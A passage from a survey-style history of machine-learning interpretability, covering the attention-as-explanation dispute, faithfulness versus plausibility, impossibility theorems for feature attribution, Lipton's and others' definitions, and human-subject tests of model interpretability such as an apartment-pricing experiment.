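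A method that fails these tests cannot help anyone debug a network, but how much a failure proves depends on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests on pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient. In ordinary photographs, where one object dominates, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps are weaker evidence against a method than they seem. Passing the tests proves even less than failing them, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

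### The dispute over attention

Attention seemed to give language researchers an explanation built into their models. In the text classifiers of the time, a recurrent network processed the words in both directions and produced a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position. An attention layer then gave the positions weights that added up to one, and the model based its prediction on the weighted average of the hidden states. Many papers highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reasons for the prediction.

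Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights were faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

For the first, they compared attention with gradients and with the change in output after deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across their classification, question-answering and inference tasks, the average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processed each word separately, the average ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the low agreement, because each of its hidden states can carry information from the whole text.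 A large weight at the position of "waste" therefore need not mean that the word itself mattered.

For the second, they took trained models and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the predictions. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one hostile film review, the original attention fell on "waste", and the predicted probability that the review was favourable was 0.01. It was still 0.01 with nearly all the attention on "was". They found such alternatives for a large share of texts. The main exception was hospital notes from which a model had identified the patient as diabetic, probably because a few words in those notes strongly indicated the diagnosis.

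Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's first set of results but not the second. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned jointly with all its others. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new attention weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation does not have to be the only one possible.

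Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. Giving every position the same weight lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another, so they dropped both datasets. They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On some data, notably the records of patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied a great deal between these models, which made the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable.

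They then trained whole models to match the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different from it as possible. This worked with no loss of accuracy, but the attention could not move as far from the original as it had when Jain and Wallace adjusted it for each text separately. Finally, to test whether the weights carried useful information, they built a simpler classifier that processed each word in isolation and forced it to use attention weights from elsewhere. The table gives its F1 scores.

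| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three tasks and practically tied for best on the fourth, so they clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. They do not necessarily show which words the original model used, because a weight can be a good hint for another classifier even if its own model draws on information from neighbouring words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation wanted, and that their trained alternatives should worry anyone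 who treats attention as the one true explanation.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants to know which words mattered should prefer attention to the saliency methods designed for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested attention as an explanation for people, using only tasks where it agreed well with other measures of importance. They concluded that even on these tasks, attention was unsuitable for increasing people's trust in a model and reliance on it. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), judged that the debate was "unlikely to be resolved soon". The 2019 experiments used recurrent networks with a single attention layer. In a transformer, each of the many layers further mixes information from different words, so the objection about positions and words is at least as strong.

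### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that much of this confusion came from conflating two standards. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They named Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that conflated the two.

They imagined a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users will learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and will make better decisions. The explanations for the right answers are therefore plausible and useful, but they are completely unfaithful, because the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The newsgroup classifier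 illustrates the reverse. The presence of the word "Posting" in a post is an absurd reason to call someone an atheist, but it seems to be close to how that model classified the post.

The difference matters most when someone believes an explanation and acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but false explanation of it. This could be worse than no explanation, because the judge has no reason to look further.

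Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. People's success at a task cannot measure it either, as the punctuation example shows. The same is true of labels showing which words *should* matter, because a faithful explanation of a mistake will not match them. Jacovi and Goldberg held readable models to the same standard, and warned against accepting Rudin's argument at face value, since researchers had also described attention as inherently interpretable before anyone tested that claim.

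The remaining tests are indirect, and each rests on an assumption that can fail. Some researchers assume that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way, so a faithful method must explain them alike. Measuring an explanation's fidelity relies on this assumption too. The symmetry network and the decision tree that matches it on all 64 rows are a counterexample. Others assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs. Heat maps also require the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently, and researchers rely on it when they test a map by erasing the words it marks as important. This assumption fails for the sickness score, because the amount a fever adds depends on whether there is a cough.

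Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to keep finding counterexamples to every method. They therefore proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness for a particular task or region of inputs, and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

### Impossibility results

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some failures are unavoidable for attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline cases. A method is linear if, when a model only adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

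Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant with an income of 40 a repayment probability of 0.8, against an average of 0.6. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be the difference, 0.2. But the predicted probability could be rising, falling or flat at an income of 40, because the model's predictions at distant incomes can be adjusted to keep the average at 0.6. The applicant therefore cannot learn from the attribution whether earning slightly more would raise the probability.

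Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many inputs. For any behaviour near x and any attribution value, some sufficiently flexible model has both. If a rule uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", its success rates for the two add up to at most one in the worst case, which is what a coin toss achieves. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

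A theorem about the worst case might not matter for networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all, then checked the predictions against the network's real behaviour. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to chance.

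Bilodeau and colleagues advised stating the question precisely and testing the model directly. To find out whether any of ten inputs affects the output, one can change them and see whether it changes, though a guarantee may require about 20,000 runs. SHAP's defenders can fairly reply that Shapley values were meant to divide credit, not to predict the effect of changes, but users often want that prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as proof that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival.

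In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a different limit, which concerns retraining. Suppose income and debt share carry almost the same information. One random seed may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another seed an equally good one that relies on debt share. An accurate ranking of the two inputs must then reverse between the models, so a ranking can stay the same without being false for one of them only if it leaves the two inputs unranked. The result builds on Breiman's Rashomon effect, and the researchers verified the proof by computer.

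In their survey, rankings were unstable on 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting interchangeable inputs as tied. This suits a scientist who wants to know what the data support, but the average may not describe the particular model that refused an applicant.

### Attribution methods in 2025 and 2026

The methods are still used despite this. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) lists LIME and SHAP among ten widely used explanation methods, and developers of new methods now routinely run the older tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies Adebayo and colleagues' weight test to a new image classifier. The methods still give different explanations for the same input and model. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) traces part of this disagreement to the methods themselves. Even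 on artificial sequences of full stops and commas, some methods favoured certain positions or symbols, and the method that differed most from the rest was also the most biased.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) extends attribution to language models that reason in several steps by linking attributions in a graph. It reports that this beat simpler attribution in all 40 comparisons on two data sets, by 11 per cent on average. The comparisons measured how the output changed when the researchers altered the parts of the input marked as important. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a text with pieces missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response may reveal little about how it handles normal text. The paper calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of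 such changes and the model has trained on inputs changed in the same way. By this standard, gradients fail the first condition and LIME-style deletion fails the second, so the paper proposes designing a model's training to support the explanation.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attribution methods with causal interventions inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability relies on the same kind of intervention, although researchers in that field had used the word "mechanistic" partly to distinguish their work from saliency maps. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a tool that splits the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into 32,768 candidate features, and applied SHAP and several other methods to estimate how much each feature influenced the model's judgement of film reviews. Then they removed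 or amplified features and measured the actual effect. The methods agreed fairly well with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is faithful. This also somewhat weakens the conclusion of Jain and Wallace's first experiment, in which the main evidence against attention was that it disagreed with gradients.

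## Lipton's separation of meanings and the dispute over terms, 2016 to 2021

By 2016 researchers were calling sparse linear models, short decision trees and neural networks with saliency maps "interpretable", usually without defining the word. After reading the literature, Lipton concluded that the word had no settled meaning, and that claims about which models were interpretable therefore only looked scientific. He had considered that everyone might agree on a meaning nobody had written down, but the papers disagreed about why anyone would want interpretability and about what made a model interpretable.

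### Five motives

Many papers said that interpretability creates trust. Lipton replied that if trust means confidence in a model's performance, a good accuracy score should be enough. Trust could also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a loan officer and a model each misjudge 10 applicants in 100. The lender loses nothing by letting the model decide if both misjudge the same ten, but if they misjudge different ones, the officer could correct some of the model's mistakes. The lender can check whether the mistakes overlap by comparing the two records, without understanding the model.

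Other researchers hoped to learn about causes by interpreting models. A simple regression can reveal a strong association between the drug thalidomide and birth defects, but an unobserved third factor could in principle produce both. Lipton therefore expected interpretation to suggest hypotheses that researchers would then have to test by experiment.

A third motive, transferability, is the hope that a model will keep working when conditions change. Using the model can itself change them, as would have happened in the pneumonia case, or people can change them on purpose, as when borrowers game their credit scores. The American credit-scoring company FICO used logistic regression partly because it was interpretable, but an interpretable model can still be easy to game.

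Lipton illustrated the fourth motive, informativeness, with a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If he only names a conference, she can't combine his knowledge with her own. The last motive was fairness, since accuracy scores can't show whether a court's predictions of reoffending discriminate by race, and new European rules were about to let people contest automated decisions. Lipton argued that to support such challenges, an explanation must contain claims that can be proved false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. "You were refused because of two late payments" meets the first requirement, since the applicant may be able to show that one was a clerical error. He found little research on explanations that people could contest.

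### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton sorted the proposed remedies by the question they answer. Transparency concerns how the model works, and he distinguished three levels of it:

- **Simulatability** applies to the whole model. A person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability** applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a tree's question picks out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
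- **Algorithmic transparency** applies to the training procedure. People understand how it behaves and can prove, for instance, that it will reach a unique solution.

"Reasonable time" is vague, though Lipton thought that human limits kept disagreement about its length within a few orders of magnitude. Simulatability can refer either to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction, and a large model may need little work per prediction. For example, a balanced decision tree with ten questions on each path contains 1,023 questions in total. A person can follow one applicant's path in a minute but can't keep the whole tree in mind.

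Post-hoc explanations address a different question, which Lipton phrased as what else the model can tell us. They include saliency maps, LIME, written reasons and lists of similar past cases. Developers can add them to an accurate model without changing it. People explain their own decisions in the same way, and the process that produces their reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Lipton noted that universities had attributed admissions decisions to qualities such as "leadership", words that often disguised discrimination. Models can also be trained to produce misleading explanations. In one system he described, a first model chose actions and a second, trained on explanations by human players, put the strategy into words. Such explanations can sound plausible without accurately describing the first model.

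In a later magazine version of the article, Lipton added that researchers had avoided saying what would make a post-hoc explanation correct, and sometimes only asked people which explanation they preferred. Jacovi and Goldberg partly addressed this complaint by distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. They named faithfulness as the standard but offered no sure way to measure it.

In the 2016 paper, Lipton also asked whether interpretability simply means "a low-level mechanistic understanding of our models" and, if so, whether this applies to features, parameters, whole models or training algorithms. He left the question open, and in the magazine version he asked only whether trust requires such understanding. Mechanistic interpretability, named four years after his paper, does not fit neatly into either of his two categories, transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Its practitioners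 examine a network after training with separate tools, as users of post-hoc methods do, but they want to know how the network works. Lipton had allowed for such overlap, since some post-hoc methods are meant to show what particular parameters do, an aim he counted as transparency. Decomposability is the closest of his three levels of transparency, provided that people may discover the meaning of a part by experiment.

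### A linear model with 5,455 inputs

The paper's best-known conclusion is that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Suppose a lender has thirty numerical facts about each applicant, and a linear model using them predicts less well than the earlier loan network with two layers of fifty units. To match the network's accuracy, the lender adds every product of two or three inputs, such as income × debt share × late payments, including squares and cubes. The model is still a weighted sum, but it now has 5,455 inputs.

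| | Linear, 30 raw inputs | Linear, 5,455 inputs | Network, 30 raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 31 | 5,456 | 4,151 |
| Simulatable | Yes | No | No |
| Inputs have a plain meaning | Yes | Only the original 30 and a few others | Yes |
| Intermediate steps have a plain meaning | Yes | Mostly not | Not without further study |
| Training has a provable unique solution | Yes | Yes, with enough varied data | No |

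The larger linear model takes more arithmetic than the network. Its weights are also hard to use, because one extra late payment changes 496 terms, and the combined effect depends on the applicant's other figures. Its only remaining advantage is the guarantee about training. Lipton's claim therefore holds, because linear models would have to be better in every respect to be "strictly" more interpretable.

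However, Lipton's argument is a little too favorable to networks. He suggested that developers often have to choose between the algorithmic transparency of linear models and the decomposability of networks, which work on raw inputs that people understand. But he defined decomposability to cover parameters and calculations as well as inputs, and the network's hundred hidden units have no obvious meaning. His argument also gives a lender no reason to prefer a network when a model with thirty raw inputs predicts just as well.

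Small linear models can mislead too. In an earlier essay for the website KDnuggets, *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), Lipton imagined a model that predicts diabetes. One would expect sugar intake to have a positive weight and exercise a negative one, but if the developers add blood glucose, a much better predictor, weight shifts to it and the other weights may even change sign. In the 2016 paper he made the same point about vaccination and flu. Suppose that 80 per cent of 1,000 old people and 10 per cent of 1,000 young people get vaccinated, and that vaccination lowers the risk of flu from 20 to 12 per cent among the old and from 4 to 2 per cent among the young. Overall, 10.9 per cent of vaccinated people catch flu, against 6.9 per cent of the others, because most of the vaccinated are old. A model without age as an input gives vaccination a positive weight, and a model with age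 gives it a negative one. Both models are transparent, and each weight correctly describes what its model does.

### Completeness and descriptive accuracy

Lipton separated the meanings of "interpretability" but did not provide a way to compare explanations. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) proposed two measures, interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it describes a system's internals simply enough for a person to understand, in words that mean something to the user. It is complete if it is accurate, and it becomes more complete as it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

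A neural network always has a perfectly complete explanation, because anyone with access to it can list all its parameters and operations. For ResNet, a widely used image classifier, the list would include about 50 million parameters and 10 billion operations per picture. A one-sentence explanation is easier to understand but lets readers predict much less of the network's behavior. Gilpin and colleagues recommended judging a method by how much completeness it loses as its explanations get simpler, across the whole range between these extremes. They considered it unethical to use a simplified description to win the trust of people who cannot understand its limits.

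They also classified methods by what each one explains. Some explain processing, or why a particular input leads to a particular output, which is like tracing the steps of a running program. LIME, saliency maps and extracted rules belong to this group. Others explain representation, or what information the network contains, which is like describing a program's data structures. A third group consists of networks designed to produce their own explanations. The researchers found the fewest methods for representation and suspected this was because such methods are hard to test. One solution was to build networks with a known fault. Researchers trained networks on pictures with the name of the class printed on top, varying how often the name was right. They could establish which networks relied on the printed words, and then check whether a method for finding concepts inside a network detected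 this.

Murdoch and colleagues approached interpretability from statistics. Their 2019 preprint defined interpretable machine learning as extracting relevant knowledge about "domain relationships contained in data", which makes the model a tool for understanding the world. Their later wording, quoted in *Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data*, also covers relationships "learned by the model". The addition matters when auditing a faulty model, because the relationships it has learned may be false.

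In their terms, restricting a model's form before training raises descriptive accuracy, because the model is easier to describe correctly, but may lower predictive accuracy. Sometimes the loss is small. One team used the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat to learn a list of seven if-then statements that predicted strokes about as well as competing methods. The first statement assigns a 58.9 per cent risk of stroke within a year to patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body. Post-hoc methods do not change the model or its predictive accuracy, so they can fall short only in descriptive accuracy or relevance to the audience.

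Murdoch and colleagues added a condition of stability, which says that nobody should interpret a part of a model that changes when the data or the model changes slightly. Their example came from neuroscientists who recorded brain cells in macaques, trained networks to predict the cells' responses to pictures, and generated the pictures that would excite each cell most. Because different networks could produce different pictures, the team fitted eighteen and looked for a consensus. Looking for a consensus makes sense for understanding the brain cell, but not for understanding how one of the eighteen networks works, because the consensus discards whatever is peculiar to that network.

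A lawsuit over admissions to Harvard University shows why this matters. Harvard's research office had fitted a logistic regression in which being Asian and not from a low-income family had a statistically significant weight of −0.418, which lowers the odds of admission by about a third when the other inputs stay the same. The plaintiffs' expert built on this analysis, while Harvard's expert included other variables and found that the effect was no longer significant. Murdoch and colleagues considered both analyses flawed because the parties were arguing about causes, and such weights establish association at best. Both models had high descriptive accuracy, since anyone could read the weights, but this did not show what had caused the admissions decisions.

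The meanings of the new terms also changed. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* gave three formal definitions of descriptive accuracy, which Murdoch and colleagues had not formally defined. But it applied "predictive accuracy" to the predictions an explanation produces and linked the term to fidelity, whereas Murdoch and colleagues had meant the model's fit to the data.

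### Incompatible uses of two words

Gilpin and colleagues considered every explainable model interpretable, but held that an interpretable model may not be explainable, because its explanations may be incomplete. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) report in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* that Biran and Cotton limited "interpretability" in 2017 to understanding a model's internal operations, so that a system could justify its outputs without being interpretable. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) reviewed fifteen surveys in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* and instead distinguished between what a model is and what an explanation method does.

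In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Broniatowski (2021) proposed using "explanation" for the mechanism behind a system's output and "interpretation" for what the output means to the user. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

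| | Interpretability | Explainability or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Biran and Cotton | People can understand the model's internal operations | Reasons for an output, which they call justification |
| Gilpin and colleagues | People can understand a description of the internals | The description is also complete |
| Rudin | The model's own form is restricted so that people can use it | A second model imitates a black box |
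| Löfström and colleagues | A passive property of the model | Something a method actively does for the user |
| Broniatowski | What an output means for the user's decision | How the mechanism produced the output |

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and prints out the weights of its short linear model beside her figures. Rudin would call the model interpretable and say it needs no separate explanation. Broniatowski would call the printout an explanation but not an interpretation. If a loan officer then advises her to build up a longer repayment record, that advice is an interpretation in Broniatowski's sense and a justification in Biran and Cotton's. A regulator who required "interpretable" lending without defining the word could receive either the printout or the advice. Broniatowski cites an American credit regulation that does not use the word and requires lenders to disclose the principal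 reasons for a refusal and accurately describe the factors they scored.

His division rests on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store information both exactly and as a simple "gist", and prefer to decide using the simplest gist that makes the distinction they need. The gist they extract depends on what they know. For example, a classifier that is right 26.7 per cent of the time on two equally common classes looks useless to a novice, but an expert sees that reversing its answers would make it right 73.3 per cent of the time.

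In Broniatowski's medical example, a model estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and advises against antibiotics. An explanation describes how the model multiplies the symptoms by their weights and adds them up. An interpretation is that antibiotics will almost certainly not help, may have unpleasant side effects, and promote resistance that harms others. The interpretation is probably more useful to the doctor, but it would be the same for any model that produced the same estimate, including one that relied on a clerical code. Such an interpretation can therefore be sound without being faithful to the model's reasoning. By these definitions, the researcher who traced debt growth through five units of the loan network was seeking an explanation, so "mechanistic interpretability" is a misnomer.

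### Krishnan's case against the concept

Some philosophers doubted that better definitions would help. Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as a small number of weights, captures them. She also argued that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. Treating a lack of interpretability as the problem mistakes one possible solution for the goal and draws attention away from other solutions.

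A regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination can, for example, submit pairs of applications that differ only in postal code and compare the answers, without looking inside the model. This works less well when nobody knows what to test for, as with the asthma rule in the pneumonia project.

Krishnan's argument about causes and reasons bears more directly on mechanistic work. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her view that the causal path through a network "does not straightforwardly map on to justificatory considerations". Similarly, a person asked why she gave an answer would not justify it by describing her neurons firing. Clancey had found a similar gap in MYCIN, whose traces showed which rule had fired but not why a doctor should accept it. A correct account of a network's internal steps may thus give a rejected applicant no reason for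 the decision, though it can still help an engineer predict or repair the network. Krishnan did not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar approach to medicine. He considers opacity a problem to the extent that it threatens two purposes, ensuring that a model works for new patients and helping doctors and machines decide well together. Sullivan sees the difficulty as mostly outside the model, in how well evidence connects the features the model relies on to the phenomenon people want to understand. The pneumonia model fits this view because its curves were readable and the danger came from how the data were produced.

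### Explanation without understanding

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) accepted that Krishnan's alternatives might work but disagreed that this made a definition pointless. They argued that the confusion came from treating explanation and understanding as the same thing, and that neural networks are already explainable by standards philosophers of science have used for decades.

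One of these standards, from the late 1940s, defines an explanation as a valid deduction of the event being explained from facts and at least one law. Erasmus and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density and agreed with expert assessments 90 per cent of the time in clinical use. The facts are the numbers that encode one picture, and the law-like premises are the network's connections and weights, together with the rule that selects the most probable class. The classification follows from these by arithmetic, and extra layers only make the deduction longer. Erasmus and colleagues argued likewise for explanations that cite statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms. They concluded that complexity never makes a network less explainable, although it does reduce people's ability to understand the explanation, which also depends partly on who they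 are.

Some philosophers hold that an explanation succeeds only if it gives its audience understanding. Erasmus and colleagues replied that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but having an explanation does not guarantee understanding. Students, for example, often learn to reproduce an explanation before they grasp it. Erasmus and colleagues admitted that their view counts many unsatisfying accounts as explanations. Both they and Gilpin and colleagues say that a full list of a network's operations is always available but seldom understandable. The two groups disagree about whether the list should be called "explainable".

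Interpretation, for Erasmus and colleagues, is something one does to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. The two-unit loan network provides an example. Its full description has two units, each of which may be switched off. For applicants with an income above 30, and a debt share and late payments high enough to switch on unit A, the description reduces to

score = 0.1 × income − 5 × debt share − late payments.

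This interpretation is local because it covers only some of the outputs that the original explanation did, but it is exact for those outputs. LIME's interpretations are usually local and approximate. Erasmus and colleagues also allowed for interpretations that keep the structure of the original explanation but put it in more familiar terms.

The definition leaves open how close the new explanation must be to the old one. They asked what relationship between two explanations would let a person understand one through the other, but conceded that similarity does not guarantee understanding. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations therefore still applies to much of what they call interpretation.

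They also observed that a network can be explained mechanistically at several levels, from the computer's circuits, through units and signals, to more intuitive activities of particular layers or units. Mechanistic interpretability clearly fits their definition, because the complete list of weights already explains an output and the researcher looks for a higher-level explanation of the same output that people can follow.

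## Human understanding as the test of an explanation, from 2017

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted a dictionary entry to define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". Because this definition includes the audience, it rules out explanations that nobody can understand. Three years later, Erasmus and colleagues were willing to call a full list of a network's operations an explanation even if nobody could understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim admitted that nobody had a formal definition of explanation, and proposed experiments to find out which explanations people understand.

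They want interpretability because developers often cannot state the whole problem formally, which is also a reason to run experiments with people. For example, developers may train a clinical system to lower patients' cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the treatment. A doctor who sees the reasons for the system's recommendations might notice this omission, but it won't show up in the system's score for lowering cholesterol. Because the explanation is meant to help someone notice what the formal objective leaves out, a better score on that objective cannot show that the explanation works.

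### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three kinds of test. Application-grounded evaluation uses real tasks, such as checking whether software that gives homework hints improves students' marks on a later test. Explanations written by people serve as a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people simpler tasks, such as choosing the better of two explanations. Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a stand-in for understanding, such as the depth of a decision tree, and ideally earlier experiments have shown that the two are linked.

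Craven and Shavlik's count of the nodes in TREPAN's trees was a functionally-grounded evaluation, but it lacked those earlier experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted stand-ins as long as the test matched the claim. Researchers who claim that short rule lists improve diagnosis should recruit doctors to test them, but they need not do so if they claim only to have found a faster way to produce the lists.

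Two of the human-grounded tasks test understanding of a model directly. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different output.

The two-unit loan network can illustrate both. A loan officer reads an explanation of the network, then sees an applicant with an income of 40, a debt share of 0.5 and two late payments. In forward simulation, the right answer is "refuse", even if this applicant would have repaid. In counterfactual simulation, the officer knows about the refusal and has to find a change that would reverse it. She could answer one fewer late payment, an income above 45 or a debt share below 0.4. The researchers can check her answer by running the network on the changed figures. An officer who has learned only that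 the network refuses most people with two late payments would pass the first test but might fail the second.

Unlike Michie's ultra-strong criterion, forward simulation does not penalise people for learning a bad model's mistakes. It also helps filter out explanations that are merely plausible, because people given a false account of the outputs will predict them wrongly. But an explanation can give the right predictions and still be wrong about the model's reasons, like the tree that used income where the loan network used postal code.

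Doshi-Velez and Kim expected the results of such tests to depend on the reader and the situation. A doctor at a bedside has little time, while a scientist can study a model for days. Experts also group information into larger "cognitive chunks", so a clinician may treat autism and ADHD together as developmental disorders where a lay reader sees two separate items. Some experts may prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller one that doesn't. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined finding out which of these factors matter with a huge table that had a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and people's measured performance in each cell. They acknowledged that filling it would be expensive because every cell requires its own experiment.

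### Why this and not that

Psychologists and philosophers had already studied how people explain things to one another. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this work to AI researchers. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) summarises Miller's account of explanations as contrastive, selective and social. They are contrastive because people want to know why one thing happened and not another. They are selective because people want a few of an event's many causes. They are social because the explainer has to fit the explanation to the listener's beliefs and expectations.

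Suppose two of the same loan applicant's neighbours got loans. The first has identical figures except for having one late payment instead of two. The second has the same number of late payments and the same debt share as the applicant, but earns 50. If she asks why the lender refused her and not the first neighbour, the answer is her second late payment. If she asks about the second neighbour, the answer is her income. Both answers are true of the one calculation the network performed for her, but neither answers the other question.

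On Miller's account, a definition of a good explanation has to mention the question and the listener as well as the model. Counting a model's weights or rules cannot show whether it is interpretable, because the same weights may be enough to answer one person's question but not another's. An explainer who selects the causes a listener expects to hear may also leave out the one that would have alarmed him, such as postal code. Miller's findings describe what people look for in an explanation, but a false explanation can have all three properties.

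### Pricing apartments with a readable model

Researchers often assume that people who can see how a simple model works will predict its outputs better, rely on it more sensibly and notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested all three assumptions in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They regarded interpretability as something researchers cannot observe directly but can study by varying a model's presentation and measuring how people behave.

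Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group saw a linear model that used only two of them:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A second group saw a model that used all eight. Two other groups saw the same models' predictions but not their weights, so the models were "black boxes" to them. The researchers chose apartments where the two models' rounded predictions agreed, with one exception, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation. A fifth group in the first experiment had no model.

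After ten practice apartments, participants in the groups that had a model moved on to twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were strange. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model predicted a price of $1,516,000. For the same apartment with one bathroom, it would have predicted $816,000.

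People who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001), but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box (p = 0.5). They would have gained from following it, because its errors on ordinary apartments were smaller than theirs. The sample was large enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so the researchers could have missed a smaller one. Participants reported more confidence in the clear two-input model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this. The difference in confidence was not significant when the experiment was repeated.

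The result for mistakes was worse, because seeing a model's weights made people less likely to correct its inflated price for the apartment with three bathrooms. They stayed closer to that price than people who could not see the weights (p = 0.003).

The other three experiments looked for the reason.

| Experiment | People | Predicting the clear two-input model | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting the model on odd apartments |
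|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | Better | No clear difference | Worse with visible weights |
| Prices cut to a tenth | 750 | Better | No clear difference | Worse with visible weights |
| Own estimates first | 1,000 | Not tested | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Warning about odd apartments | 800 | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with visible weights, unless warned |

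The second experiment ruled out the possibility that New York's high prices had confused people. In the third, participants estimated every price before they heard of the model. This let the researchers measure the "weight of advice":

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

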